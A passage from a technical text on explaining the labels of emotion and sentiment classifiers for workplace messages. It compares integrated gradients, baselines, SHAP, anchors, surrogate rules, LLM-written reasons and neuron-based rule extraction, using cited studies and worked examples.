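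In *Integration of Explainable AI Techniques with Large Language Models for Enhanced Interpretability*, Thogesan, Nugaliyadde and Wong (2025) examined a sentiment classifier trained on film reviews. Their program splits a sentence into grammatical phrases and removes whole phrases. They also calculated scores at two stages inside the model. The phrase "a fresh, quirky charm" scored as negative at the first stage, but the clause containing it scored as strongly positive at the next. Thogesan and colleagues attributed the negative score to patterns the model had learned from critical reviews, which is a reasonable guess but can't be confirmed from the scores.

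### Integrated gradients

A language model first turns each word into an embedding, a list of several hundred numbers. Integrated gradients uses the gradient, which measures how fast the output changes when one of those numbers changes slightly. Computing the gradient requires access to the model's internal weights, so the method doesn't work for a prompted model that an employer can reach only through a supplier's interface.

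The gradient at the message itself can miss a word's effect. Suppose an embedding were a single number running from 0 (no information) to 1 (the actual word). As the number rises from 0 to 0.5, the frustration score climbs steadily from 0.10 to 0.90, and then it stays there. The gradient at the actual word is therefore zero. Integrated gradients avoids this problem by averaging the gradient along the whole path. The slope is 1.6 over the first half and 0 over the second, so the average is 0.8, which is the amount the word raised the score.

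*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) defines the attribution of embedding number *i* as

$$IG_i(x)=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial F\bigl(x'+\alpha(x-x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

where *F* is the classifier's output, *x* holds the message's embeddings and *x′* is the baseline, a stand-in for a message with no information. In practice a program moves from the baseline to the message in equal steps, averages the gradients, multiplies by the distance travelled, and adds up the results for all the numbers in a word's embedding.

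The attributions then add up to the difference between the output on the message and the output on the baseline, a property called completeness. Completeness doesn't guarantee that the method divided this difference correctly. Giving "thanks in advance" the entire 0.80 in the earlier example would also satisfy completeness. *Explainable Transformer Models for Human Emotion Recognition* therefore goes too far in treating completeness as a mathematical proof of correctness. The study also rescales the scores for its charts, so the bars no longer have to add up to the difference.

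The method also has no single version. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021) lists eight, depending on whether the program uses 100 or 1,000 steps, a zero or a mask baseline, and probabilities or the raw scores behind them. Another difficulty is that a point halfway between a baseline and the embedding of "twice" isn't a word, and the model may never have received a similar input. *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (2025) describes two variants. One bends the path to fit the separate points that real words occupy, and the other changes one word at a time while keeping the rest of the sentence fixed.

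### What stands in for a missing word

A program can remove a word from a message in several ways, and each depends on an assumption about how the classifier processes the altered message.

| What replaces the word | What this assumes |
|---|---|
| Nothing (plain deletion) | The classifier handles broken grammar as it would handle an ordinary message |
| A mask token, which stood for hidden words in training | The classifier treats it as "some word, unknown which" |
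| A padding token, which fills up short inputs | The classifier treats it as empty space |
| An embedding of zeros, or the average embedding | That point carries no meaning for the model |
| Words drawn at random from other messages | Words occur independently of one another |
| Words that usually accompany the ones kept | A word deserves credit for its usual companions |

The original suggestion for a text baseline was zeros. *Sequential Integrated Gradients* (2023) argues for the mask token rather than padding, because the padding embedding is untrained and could happen to be close to some words and far from others. *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* (2024) also prefers the mask, but for the opposite reason, that training may have altered the padding embedding. It measured a model's output on sequences containing only mask tokens or only padding tokens, which should be near zero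 for a good baseline. At 50 tokens, the mask gave 0.08 and padding gave 0.69. At one token, both gave about 1.4, so even the mask isn't a neutral baseline for very short messages such as "Noted."

Most large language models generate text one word at a time and have no trained mask token. According to *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), such models never learned to treat zeros or padding as missing information. A highlight made by replacing words with zeros or padding may therefore partly reflect the model's reaction to unfamiliar input.

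SHAP has a similar difficulty. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) explains that Lundberg and Lee first defined the output for a partial input as the average output given the known features. If people in an office who write "still waiting" nearly always add "asked for twice", that definition can give "still waiting" a high score even if the classifier ignores it. Common approximations avoid this by treating words as independent, as *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022) notes, but they test the classifier on combinations nobody would write.

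Baselines are a particular problem for neutral labels, which most workplace messages get. A classifier may well give an empty message, used as the baseline, a 0.95 probability of being neutral. If a neutral message also scores 0.95, there is no difference to attribute to its words, and the highlights will mostly show small effects that cancel out. It would be better to tell users that the classifier found no strong signs of emotion.

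### Highlights learned from people

Some programs learn from examples which words people would mark, and highlight those words without examining a classifier. Sarker, Sultana and colleagues (2023), in *ToxiSpanSE*, built such a program for toxic comments in code reviews, where software developers discuss each other's changes. They started with 19,651 comments, of which earlier work had labelled 3,757 as toxic. Two people independently marked the toxic words in those 3,757, such as "sucked" in "Yeah that sucked, fixed done." The two disagreed at least partly on 928 comments, which they settled by discussion, but their agreement was high, at 0.81 on a measure similar to kappa.

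A RoBERTa model then learned to estimate the probability that each word belongs to a marked passage, and the program highlights words whose probability is above a threshold. For toxic words, it reached an F1 score of 0.88, with a precision of 0.87 and a recall of 0.93.

Sarker and colleagues call ToxiSpanSE explainable because it can pinpoint the words responsible for a toxic classification. However, its 0.88 score measures plausibility, meaning how closely its highlights match human highlights. The score can't show that the highlights are faithful to a separate classifier, such as Sarker's earlier tool ToxiCR, which labels whole comments. If a moderator's screen showed ToxiCR's label with ToxiSpanSE's highlights, the highlights could match human judgement perfectly even though ToxiCR's label was based on something else.

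A product can close this gap by labelling a comment toxic exactly when the span marker highlights something in it. The highlights then determine the label, but nothing explains why the model marked "sucked".

Frustration is probably harder to mark than toxicity, because insults tend to be confined to particular words. *SEER* (Sampath, Aran and Mower Provost, 2025) tested how well 14 open large language models could pick out the phrases that express emotion in transcribed speech. Two trained students together marked the correct phrases. The best model reached an F1 score of 0.673 on single sentences, even though the researchers had kept only those on which both students accepted GPT-4.1's emotion label. On passages of five sentences, which included many neutral ones, no model exceeded 0.41. The models relied too much on explicit emotion words such as "grateful" and marked neutral text as emotional.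 In workplace messages, both errors would cause routine courtesies to be highlighted.

### Reasons written by large language models

A large language model can also supply the reason in words. A developer can ask it to list the most important words, black them out, rewrite the message so that the label would change, or explain the label. The developer can ask for the reason before or after the label.

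The model writes its reason as it writes any other text, and nothing in that process makes the reason match what produced the label. If the model has learned to imitate the reasons people give but solves the task differently, its reasons will be plausible but wrong. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (2025) points out that only reasoning written before the answer can have caused it. A reason written afterwards may still describe the cause correctly. When a fine-tuned classifier assigns the label and a separate language model writes the reason, the language model is given only the message and the label, so its reason is a guess.

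Product teams may also want the cause of the emotion, which differs from the evidence for it. In the running message, the cause is the missing numbers and the evidence is "asked for twice". *Uncovering the Causes of Emotions in Software Developer Communication Using Zero-shot LLMs* (Imran, Chatterjee and Damevski, 2023) tested whether language models could name the causes of developers' emotions in 450 GitHub comments. For one frustrated comment about an app's opening screen, the right answer was "the ux is pretty awful" ("ux" means user experience). The models' answers reached 0.598 on BLEU-2, which measures the overlap in single words and word pairs with a human answer, where 1 is a perfect match.

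This is a fairly good result for finding what upset people, but it doesn't show what led to a classifier's label. The same models labelled emotions poorly. With a simple prompt, their F1 scores on GitHub comments were between 0.23 and 0.42, compared with 0.59 for a fine-tuned RoBERTa. All three missed the anger in a comment that opened with "Any updates on this?" and called an on-screen keyboard "really annoying". The models date from 2023 and were prompted to name the emotion the comment aroused in the reader, which may have lowered their scores. A team could sensibly combine RoBERTa's labels with a language model's causes, as long as the screen presents the cause as a summary of the complaint and not as the reason for the label.

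Written reasons can score highly by professional standards. In *T-FIX*, Havaldar, You and colleagues (2025) worked with psychologists to list the cues that matter when judging emotion, then measured how far models' explanations of emotion labels on 100 Reddit comments relied on those cues. When simply asked for an explanation, GPT-5.2 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 both scored about 0.91 out of 1. Across the study's seven tasks, however, these scores were not consistently related to whether the answers were correct. A manager therefore can't tell from an expert-sounding reason that the label is right, and Havaldar and colleagues treat faithfulness as separate from both.

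### Tests on sentiment and emotion labels

A simple way to test a written reason is to change the words it names and see whether the label changes. Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, did this with tweets from the Sentiment140 collection. Two versions of Tulu 2, an open model, labelled each tweet and named the most important word. The researchers then replaced that word with a redaction marker and asked for a new label. The label changed in only 12% of cases for the smaller model and 14% for the larger one.

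No choice of words could have brought those figures to 100%. Doi and colleagues also searched for the most influential word in each text by redacting each word in turn. On a set of 1,000 texts, redacting the most influential word changed the label 34% of the time for the smaller model and 30% for the larger. Redacting the words the models chose themselves changed the label between a third and a half as often.

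Training the models on the words found by the search raised their scores to 30% and 26%. It also made them better at rewriting a text to change its label. The larger model's success rate at this rose from 30% to 60%, though that was after training on examples of rewriting. Since the search and the test both rely on redaction, part of the gain may come from learning what scores well on the test.

In *Can LLMs Faithfully Explain Themselves in Low-Resource Languages?*, Mehrazar, Yousefi and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test on 300 Persian sentences with six emotion labels. Each of four models named five words as the biggest influences on its label. When GPT-4o gave its label before naming the words, replacing those words changed the label 38% of the time, and keeping only those words changed it 22% of the time. So the five words were usually enough to produce the label, but the model often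 gave the same label without them.

For the other three models, replacing the words changed the label in 30% to 53% of cases. The study doesn't report the effect of removing five random words, which in a short sentence could be most of the text. The figure for human readers was also 53%, but different people read the full and altered versions, so some of those changes are ordinary disagreement. Another measure, the drop in the model's confidence, depended heavily on how the researchers scaled the confidence scores. For GPT-4-turbo, the average drop was 47 percentage points before they corrected for overconfidence and 18 afterwards.

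Most of the models also did better overall when they gave the label before the reason, although a reason written afterwards can't have caused the label. Listing words before the label doesn't force a model to use them, because it still has the whole sentence as input when it chooses the label.

Mehrazar and colleagues also compared the words the models chose with those chosen by 25 Persian speakers. The models' choices overlapped more with each other than with the people's. People favoured emotional and colloquial expressions, while the models chose central but neutral words. By Jacovi and Goldberg's distinction, this mismatch is a problem for plausibility, though the researchers treat it as a problem for faithfulness.

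Studies of other tasks have found more serious failures. *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?* (Dehghanighobadi, 2025) reports that when models rewrite a text to change its label, they often fail to give the rewritten text the new label. *Walk the Talk?* (Matton, 2025) used a second language model to change whole concepts in a question and estimated how much each one affected the answer. It found that some explanations did not mention the influence of social bias. Employers can run a similar test by changing only the sender's name. If changing "Priya" to "Peter" changes the label from "frustrated" to "assertive", a reason that cites only "asked for twice" omits the effect of the name.

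### Consistency and faithfulness

Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, argue that such tests measure self-consistency rather than faithfulness, because they change the input and check whether the outputs fit together. A faithful explanation has to pass, but an unfaithful one can too, because a model could produce its labels and its reasons through separate internal processes that happen to agree. When they ran several tests on the same 11 open models and five tasks, the results differed widely.

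Parcalabescu and Frank's own measure, CC-SHAP, calculates Shapley values for the label and for the words of the written reason, then compares the two sets. If "still waiting" contributed most to the label and "thanks in advance" contributed most to the reason, the explanation scores badly. This shows more about how the model uses the message, but they say that it too measures self-consistency. It is also slow. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) puts its practical limit at around 100 cases and uses a version based on LIME to cover tens of thousands.

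How much this objection matters depends on whether the product's explanations describe the model's outputs or its internal processing. Deleting words from a message is enough to test a claim about outputs. But "The model concluded that the sender was losing patience" is a claim about internal processing, which no number of consistent outputs can establish. Developers can avoid this problem by making claims only about outputs.

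Even claims about outputs need care with language models, because the same prompt can produce different labels on different runs. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) gives this as one reason the usual tests are poorly suited to models' explanations of themselves. If the unedited reminder is labeled "negative" in seven runs out of ten, a single "neutral" after deleting "twice" is very weak evidence that the deletion changed the label. The tester has to run both versions repeatedly and compare how often each label appears.

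The best evidence for written reasons is that they help predict what a model will do. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), other models tried to predict a model's answers with and without its explanations. The explanations raised accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, and for the best models they corrected roughly a third of the wrong predictions. Written reasons therefore contain information about a model's behaviour, but someone relying on them to predict the next label would still often be wrong.

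## Rules fitted to the classifier from outside

A rule such as "if a message contains 'still waiting', label it negative" explains one message's label and also predicts the labels of others. Anyone with an archive of labelled messages can count how often those predictions are right. Developers can make such rules without looking inside the classifier, which is useful when they buy labels from a supplier. Some write the rules without running the classifier, some fit them to its labels on thousands of messages, and some rerun it on altered copies of a single message.

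### Keyword rule layers

When the classifier labels the reminder about the numbers negative, a keyword rule layer searches the text for phrases on its negative list, finds "still waiting", and inserts it into a sentence template. The label is the only information the layer receives from the classifier.

In the earlier invented example, deleting "still waiting" lowered the reminder's probability of being negative only to 0.70, while deleting "asked for twice" lowered it to 0.40. If the product labels a message negative when that probability is above 0.50, the reminder stays negative without "still waiting", the phrase in the displayed reason. Deleting "asked for twice" changes the label to neutral, even though "still waiting" remains in the message.

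Users are unlikely to notice the problem, because the layer only runs on flagged messages. Suppose the classifier labels 50 of 1,000 messages negative. "Still waiting" occurs in 40 of the 1,000, and 18 of those are labeled negative. Users see the phrase given as the reason for those 18 labels, but never see the other 22 messages that contain it. The phrase has a rule precision of 45%, but it would appear to be 100% from the messages users see.

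*Emotion AWARE*, a system that scores up to 14 emotions in a text, has a subtler version of this gap. A fine-tuned language model turns the whole text into an embedding, and the system finds the nearest emotion terms in a lexicon of 1,120. Each emotion's score is the sum of its terms' weights, with closer terms weighted more heavily. The system chooses which words to display in a separate step, by comparing each word's embedding with the average embedding of the text and taking the most similar words. A word can therefore be displayed because it is typical of the text, even if it did not raise the anger score. The displayed words still affect the scores somewhat, because the system adjusts the scores when it finds words such as "not" or "very" next to them.

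For "The movie had a great start, but the ending was awful", the system displays "awful" and "great". Examples like this one, and the paper's lists of the most frequent keywords for each emotion in a collection of fairy tales, are evidence that the explanations are plausible. Deleting "awful" and running the system again would test whether the word affected the output.

Hand-written rules can be held to a stricter standard. *Reading Is Not Leaking* (Al Ameen, 2026) describes a system that infers private facts about companies from public records. It has 42 hand-written business rules, one of which treats a stop in job postings after a period of hiring as a sign of a hiring freeze. Al Ameen measured each rule's precision on computer-generated companies set aside for testing. A rule may supply an answer only if the lower end of the confidence interval for its precision is higher than the accuracy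 of guessing the most common answer for the same companies.

One rule out of 42 passed, with a precision of 0.74. Three others beat the base rate of the answer they predict but did not pass, so the system shows them as weak guesses, along with their measured precision. One of these three still beat its base rate on new companies, with a precision of 0.73 against a base rate of 0.47. The remaining 38 either showed no measured advantage or applied to none of the generated companies.

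The same procedure works for predicting a classifier's label. Of the 40 messages containing "still waiting", 18 were labeled negative, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 31% to 60%. Even the lower end is far above the 5% base rate for negative labels. But always guessing "not negative" would be right for 55% of these messages, so by Al Ameen's standard, predicting a negative label from the phrase is a weak guess. The screen could accurately show that messages with this phrase get a negative label 45% of the time, compared with 5% of all messages. Even a rule that met the standard would predict the label without showing which words caused it, since the classifier might be responding to other words that tend to appear in the same messages.

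### Surrogate trees and rule lists

Instead of writing rules by hand, a developer can fit them to the classifier's labels:

1. Run the classifier on several thousand messages from the channel and record its labels.
2. Describe each message by readable features, such as whether it contains "waiting".
3. Let a program find the feature that best separates the messages by label, split them on it, and repeat within each group until the tree reaches a size limit.
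4. Compare the tree's labels with the classifier's on messages that played no part in the fitting.

The tree must be trained on the classifier's labels, including the wrong ones, because it is meant to imitate the classifier. Ramon, Martens and colleagues (2021), in *Metafeatures-Based Rule-Extraction for Classifiers on Behavioral and Textual Data*, note that this can improve fidelity substantially compared with fitting the tree to the correct labels. Each path from the top of the tree to an end point, called a leaf, is a rule. A rule list is similar, except that the program tries the rules in order and uses the first one that applies.

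Suppose a small tree labels a message negative if it contains both "still waiting" and "asked", and "not negative" otherwise. In the invented archive, 16 of the 1,000 messages contain both, and the classifier labels 15 of them negative. The tree agrees with the classifier on 964 messages, a fidelity of 96.4%, but labelling every message "not negative" would reach 95%. The number of negative labels the tree reproduces is more useful, and it reproduces only 15 of the classifier's 50.

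Balanced fidelity, which averages the agreement on each label, exposes this. It is about 65% for the small tree and 50% for the tree with no rules. State, Ruggieri and Turini (2026), in *REASONX*, a tool for questioning decision trees, also use fidelity at each leaf, the estimated chance that the classifier gives the same label as the tree to a case that ends up there. For the negative leaf in the example this is 15 out of 16, so the rule is reliable where it applies, but it doesn't apply to most of the negative messages. State and colleagues treat high fidelity as a condition for reading the tree as an account of the classifier.

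Adding rules to cover the other 35 negative messages would make the tree hard to read. Ramon and colleagues cite an earlier attempt on text in which the rules imitated the classifier closely but numbered in the hundreds. Text requires many rules because most words appear in few messages. They give a similar example from Facebook, where a model predicted personal traits from the pages people had liked. Users had liked an average of 170 pages out of 55,814, so even the best predictors of high intelligence, which included "Curly Fries", applied to only a small fraction of the people the model classified as intelligent.

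Their remedy is to build the rules from groups of features. A group called "chasing a reply" could contain "still waiting", "any update", "following up" and "second reminder", and one rule about the group could replace four rules about individual phrases. In tests on nine datasets of behaviour and text, rules made from groups matched the classifier's predictions more closely than rules made from single features.

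Grouping phrases into one rule introduces a new kind of error. If the classifier reacts to "still waiting" and "second reminder" but ignores "following up", a rule that groups all three can still have good fidelity, but an employee who wrote only "following up" would receive a false reason. Naming the group "impatience" would be even more misleading, since the name describes the writer and the rule only detects phrases. Developers can guard against this by checking each phrase in a group separately and showing the matched phrase alongside the group's name.

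Hemenway and Wolfe (2026), in *Feature-Based Explainability of Transformer Scoring Models*, show how to check a surrogate before interpreting it. They trained language models to score about 12,700 school essays for each of three writing tasks, once for expression and once for conventions such as grammar. They then described every essay by 61 readable features, including sentence length and use of transition words, tried four ways of reproducing the models' scores from these features, and interpreted only the surrogate that fitted best.

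| Surrogate | Share of variation in the models' scores reproduced |
|---|---|
| Six groups of features chosen by the researchers | 33–57% |
| Groups found by clustering similar features | 26–55% |
| Groups found by factor analysis | 43–86% |
| Random forest on the individual features | 81–95% |

Grouping looks harmful here, although it helped Ramon and colleagues. The two results are compatible because a feature like average sentence length has a value for every essay, so grouping can't improve its coverage and only discards detail. The comparison also favours the random forest because it can represent interactions between features, which the linear models fitted to the groups can't. However, only the forest was evaluated on essays it had not been fitted to, which favours the linear models.

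The best surrogate, a random forest, was also the least readable. It averages 100 decision trees, each up to ten levels deep, so Hemenway and Wolfe needed SHAP to find out which features influenced its predictions. This explains the forest, and applies to the language model only as far as the forest imitates it. Hemenway and Wolfe also warn that feature names can mislead, since one called "average word frequency" was calculated from word length. Features called "tone" or "urgency" in a workplace surrogate would need to be checked for the same problem.

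Even near-perfect fidelity doesn't guarantee that a surrogate will respond to changes as the classifier does. *AtomEx* (2026) fits short scorecards to image classifiers, giving points for groups of image parts. Across twenty randomly chosen classes, the scorecards reached a balanced fidelity of 98.42%. Yet when the researchers deleted parts of an image and the classifier changed its decision, the scorecard's decision rarely changed too. The same can happen with text. If "still waiting" and "asked for twice" nearly always occur together, a rule about either phrase will match the labels equally well, and the only way to distinguish the rules is to test them on messages with one phrase removed.

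### Anchors

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, argue that a surrogate for the whole classifier misleads people, because users can't tell where it is faithful. Their method looks for a rule that explains one label. An *anchor* is a set of words from the message that is enough to keep the label nearly always the same, whatever happens to the other words. Two quantities describe a candidate rule *A*:

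$$\mathrm{prec}(A)=\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D(z\mid A)}\bigl[\mathbf{1}\{f(z)=f(x)\}\bigr],\qquad \mathrm{cov}(A)=\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D(z)}\bigl[A(z)\bigr]$$

Here *f* is the classifier, *x* is the message, and *D* produces altered copies *z* of it. *A*(*z*) is 1 if the copy contains all the words in the rule and 0 otherwise. A rule's precision is the share of copies containing its words that get the original label, and its coverage is the share of all copies that contain those words. Among rules that have a precision of at least 0.95 at a chosen level of confidence, the method searches for the one with the highest coverage.

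The frustration scores used earlier for LIME and Shapley values can also illustrate this. Suppose the classifier labels a message "frustrated" when its score is above 0.50. Keeping or removing each of three phrases gives eight equally likely copies of the message.

| Rule | Copies containing the phrases | Labelled "frustrated" | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty rule | 8 | 2 | 25% | 100% |
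| "thanks in advance" | 4 | 1 | 25% | 50% |
| "still waiting" | 4 | 2 | 50% | 50% |
| "twice" | 4 | 2 | 50% | 50% |
| "still waiting" and "thanks in advance" | 2 | 1 | 50% | 25% |
| "twice" and "thanks in advance" | 2 | 1 | 50% | 25% |
| "still waiting" and "twice" | 2 | 2 | 100% | 25% |

The search starts from the empty rule, which applies to everything, and adds one word at a time. No single phrase reaches 95% here, so the search tries pairs and returns "still waiting" and "twice". This pair is a better explanation than the single phrase a keyword layer would show, and it captures the joint effect that LIME's linear model could not represent.

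A real message has too many altered copies to test, so the program samples some, keeps the ten most promising rules in each round, and draws more samples for the candidates that are hardest to tell apart. Ribeiro and colleagues report that each explanation took between a few seconds and a few minutes.

### Neutral messages and empty rules

Anchors has trouble explaining very common labels. Suppose a classifier labels 96% of an office's messages neutral, and does the same for 96% of the altered copies of a neutral message. The empty rule then has a precision of 0.96, above the threshold of 0.95, so the search can stop before adding any words. The resulting explanation is a rule that labels every message neutral.

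Seldon's *Anchors*, the documentation for a widely used version of the method, describes empty rules as typical of very imbalanced data. An empty rule means that no particular words are needed for the label, and a product could accurately display it as "no specific words led to this label". Forcing the program to name a word would be worse, because a rule such as "contains 'thanks', so neutral" could have a precision of 97% when the classifier already labels 96% of all messages neutral.

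Raising the threshold to 0.99 would exclude the empty rule in this example, but it would also make the rules for other labels longer. Rules for rare labels already tend to be long. If the classifier labels 2% of messages angry, a rule may need many words to raise that share to 95%. Ribeiro and colleagues warn that anchors for very rare labels and borderline cases may be complex and have low coverage. Their tests on tables of personal and financial data used models trained on balanced datasets, so they avoided much of the difficulty a workplace classifier presents.

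### What an anchor leaves out

*A Sea of Words* (Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau, 2022) proves that if a version of Anchors checks every possible rule, the anchor it produces will not contain any word the classifier ignores. A keyword rule layer does not have this guarantee. The proof covers classifiers that work from weighted word counts, but not modern language models, which also use word order and context.

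An anchor can leave out words the classifier uses. Lopardo and Garreau (2022), in *Comparing Feature Importance and Rule Extraction for Interpretability on Text Data*, tested Anchors on classifiers whose rules they had written themselves. One labelled a review positive if it contained "good", or both "not" and "bad". For a review with all three words, Anchors returned only "good", because that word was enough for the label. It returned the same anchor for a classifier that checked only for "good". But under the first classifier, the review would still be labelled positive if "good" were deleted, because it would still contain "not" and "bad".

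Repeating a word can also remove it from the explanation. Another of their classifiers required both "very" and "good". When a review contained "very" four times, the anchor included both words, but with a fifth "very" it shrank to "good". The standard program gives each occurrence of a word outside the rule a 50% chance of being replaced. The probability that at least one "very" survives is therefore 1 − (1/2)⁴ = 93.75% with four occurrences, just below the threshold, and 1 − (1/2)⁵ = 96.9% with five, which is above it. In the same way, the explanation for an email thread that quotes the same complaint five times could omit that complaint.

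Lopardo and Garreau also compared anchors with the words that mattered most to simple linear classifiers. The average overlap, where 1 means identical sets of words, was 0.67 for restaurant reviews, 0.29 for Yelp reviews and 0.22 for film reviews. LIME did better. The test is somewhat unfair to Anchors, which is designed to find a small sufficient set of words rather than the most important ones. But a manager who reads "flagged because" will probably assume that the words shown are the most important.

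Precision measured on altered copies may not hold for real messages either. Lopardo and colleagues note that the standard program replaces words with the token "UNK", whereas the original paper describes replacing them with similar words. Neither method is likely to turn the reminder into "I'm still waiting to hear a complaint about the new office, and I've asked twice", which is cheerful but contains both phrases of the anchor. To learn whether an anchor works as a general rule, a developer has to count the classifier's labels on real messages that contain the anchor's words.

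### From single explanations to general rules

*EXSUM* (Zhou, Ribeiro and Shah, 2022) provides a way to measure how wrong readers can be when they take one explanation as a general rule. Zhou and colleagues used SHAP to explain a RoBERTa sentiment classifier's labels for sentences from film reviews. In one sentence, the word "memorable" had an attribution of 0.48. Only 3.1% of words more positive than "memorable" pushed the classifier at least that hard towards "positive", though a reader might conclude from the example that all of them would. For the rule to hold about 90% of the time, it had to allow any attribution from −0.01 to 1, a range too wide to be much use to a reader.

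An ExSum rule specifies a type of word and a range for its attributions. The rule's *coverage* is the share of all words to which it applies, and its *validity* is the share of those words whose attributions fall within the range. Its *sharpness* measures how informative the range is, and equals 1 minus the chance that a randomly chosen word's attribution falls within it. Zhou and colleagues wrote nine rules using 300 sentences, adjusting the ranges to reach about 90% validity.

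| Type of word | Coverage | Validity | Sharpness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 1.2% | 89.5% | 65.1% |
| Strongly negative adjectives | 3.2% | 91.6% | 83.5% |
| Strongly positive words | 5.1% | 91.9% | 40.0% |
| Other strongly negative words | 1.2% | 89.9% | 71.4% |
| Names of people | 2.4% | 90.9% | 28.4% |
| Stop words such as "the" and "of" | 47.5% | 90.8% | 23.5% |
| Words with no sentiment | 17.1% | 90.0% | 15.6% |
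| Weakly positive words | 15.4% | 91.2% | 11.3% |
| Weakly negative words | 5.7% | 91.7% | 31.4% |
| All nine rules, on 1,910 new sentences | 100% | 89.4% | 26.2% |

Given the sharpness in the last row, attributions picked at random would fall within the ranges about 74% of the time, so the rules add only about 15 percentage points. They work best for strongly negative adjectives, which is encouraging for explaining blunt complaints, and worst for the mild and ordinary words that make up most of a polite reminder.

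The rules also showed that stop words sometimes influenced the output more than strongly emotional words did, and that the stop words' attributions leaned positive. Zhou and colleagues trace this to SHAP's masking, which leaves ungrammatical sentences that the classifier tends to score as more negative. ExSum takes the attributions as given, so part of what its rules describe may come from the explanation method.

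### The case for and against showing these rules

Rules are easy to read and quick to apply. Ribeiro and colleagues asked 26 students with machine-learning training to predict what various models would do, and to answer only when they were very confident. On income data, students who had seen one rule, called an anchor, were right every time they answered, while those who had seen one LIME explanation were right 68% of the time. Predictions took 13 seconds each with an anchor and 28.5 with LIME. Students answered 43% of the questions with an anchor, compared with 89% with LIME, because they could see when the rule didn't apply.

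That restraint is the best argument for rules with explicit conditions. The accuracy advantage was less consistent, since it disappeared on the income data after a second explanation, and LIME did equally well on the reoffending data after the first. None of the tasks involved classifying messages. The students were also told to answer only when very confident, and employees reading a sentence on a dashboard can't be expected to be as cautious.

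Rules are also easy to check. You can count how the classifier labelled every archived message containing "still waiting" with one search and no access to the classifier's weights. Finding an anchor takes more work, and it can be expensive with a prompted language model if the provider charges for every run. In the example with 96% neutral labels, the program might need a thousand or more altered copies to be confident that the precision exceeds 95%.

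The main objection is that readers can draw a stronger conclusion from a readable rule than the method supports. A keyword layer provides no evidence about the classifier until someone measures its rules against the classifier. A surrogate supports claims about how often labels and words occur together, and an anchor supports claims about altered copies of one message. Only experiments that change the message can justify saying that certain words caused a label, and a full audit would compare the effect of deleting the words named in the rule with that of deleting random ones.

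Developers can word an explanation to match the evidence they have. They need a count from the archive and a comparison with the base rate to say "Messages with this phrase usually get this label", and an anchor to say "Changing the other words rarely changes this label". They need to recheck both statements whenever the supplier updates the classifier.

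## Rules extracted from the classifier's internal states

Surrogates and anchors state their conditions in words from the message, because an outsider can't observe anything else. A fine-tuned language model turns those words into thousands of intermediate numbers, layer by layer, and computes its label from them. Some recent methods extract rules about these numbers. The rules refer to values the classifier computed, but an employee couldn't understand one until someone translated it. Like integrated gradients, these methods need access to the model's weights.

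### NEUROLOGIC: from neurons to keywords

*NEUROLOGIC* (Geng, Xing and colleagues, 2025) extracts rules from DistilBERT, a small six-layer language model, fine-tuned to sort tweets into anger, joy, optimism and sadness. The method selects neurons, combines them into rules, and then looks for keywords that correspond to the rules.

A neuron here is one of the numbers the model computes at a given layer. For each neuron and each emotion, the program searches for the threshold that best separates tweets with that emotion from all others. It scores the result by *purity*:

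$$\mathrm{Purity}(t)=\frac{|\{x\in X_c : z(x)\ge t\}|}{|X_c|}+\frac{|\{x\in X_{\neg c} : z(x)<t\}|}{|X_{\neg c}|}$$

Here, *z*(*x*) is the neuron's value for tweet *x*, *t* is the threshold, *X*<sub>c</sub> is the set of tweets with the emotion, and *X*<sub>¬c</sub> is the set of tweets without it. Suppose a neuron reaches its threshold on 80 of 100 sad tweets and stays below it on 90 of 100 other tweets. Its purity is 0.80 + 0.90 = 1.70. A useless neuron scores about 1 and a perfect one scores 2. The program keeps the 15 purest neurons for each emotion.

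Each of these neurons is now a yes-or-no condition, so every sad tweet produces a pattern of 15 yes-or-no values. The first version of the rule labels a tweet sad if it matches any pattern that a known sad tweet produced. That rule is long and some of its conditions are accidental, so a decision tree shortens it. For example, if "A and B and C" and "A and B and not C" both indicate sadness, the rule needs only "A and B". For the last layer, 114 patterns remained across the four emotions, with just under five conditions each on average.

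To translate the rules into words, the program masks one word of a tweet at a time and runs the model again. If masking a word switches a neuron in the rule on or off, the word becomes a keyword, stored with a rough position such as "at the end of the sentence". In the first layer, the keywords for sadness were mostly words like "the", "of" and "when". In the last layer, they included "sad", "lost", "depression" and "nightmare".

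Masking a word can switch a neuron without changing the label, because the tweet may still match another pattern. Some keywords are also based on very little evidence. "Heyday" became a keyword for three joy neurons in the fifth layer, although masking it had switched each of them only once or twice.

Masking can still help a team notice that its classifier may have learned from near-identical posts. The words "ly" and "musically" were among the strongest keywords for joy in the first layer, with 27 switches each. They probably come from such posts, shared from the video apps live.ly and musical.ly.

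### What the NEUROLOGIC scores measure

Measured against the emotion labels in the dataset, the last-layer rules are 80.58% accurate and DistilBERT is 80.59% accurate. These figures don't show how closely the rules reproduce DistilBERT's predictions. If the two made their mistakes on different tweets, they could disagree on almost 39% of all tweets.

The real disagreement is probably much smaller, since the rules use DistilBERT's own neurons. Geng and colleagues report no fidelity figure for DistilBERT, but they report 90% to 93% for small networks on four non-text datasets. They appear to have chosen the neurons and thresholds using the dataset's labels instead of DistilBERT's predictions. If so, the rules are a second classifier built from DistilBERT's neurons, and they were not fitted to reproduce its mistakes.

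The keywords taken from DistilBERT found sad tweets with an F1 of 0.499, compared with 0.297 for EmoLex, a general list of emotion words. EmoLex tags a tweet as sad if it contains any word on its sadness list, which includes "terrorism" and "feeling". The F1 score doesn't measure how often the keywords match DistilBERT's own sadness label.

The 80.58% figure applies to conditions such as "neuron 298 is above its threshold", which mean nothing to an employee. The readable version is a list of words like "sad" and "depression", and a supplier could easily quote the 80.58% beside it even though the figure doesn't apply to that list. The list misses or mislabels many tweets, and it would have little to match in a message such as "Still waiting on the numbers I asked for twice."

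### J-Miner: a scorecard of internal variables

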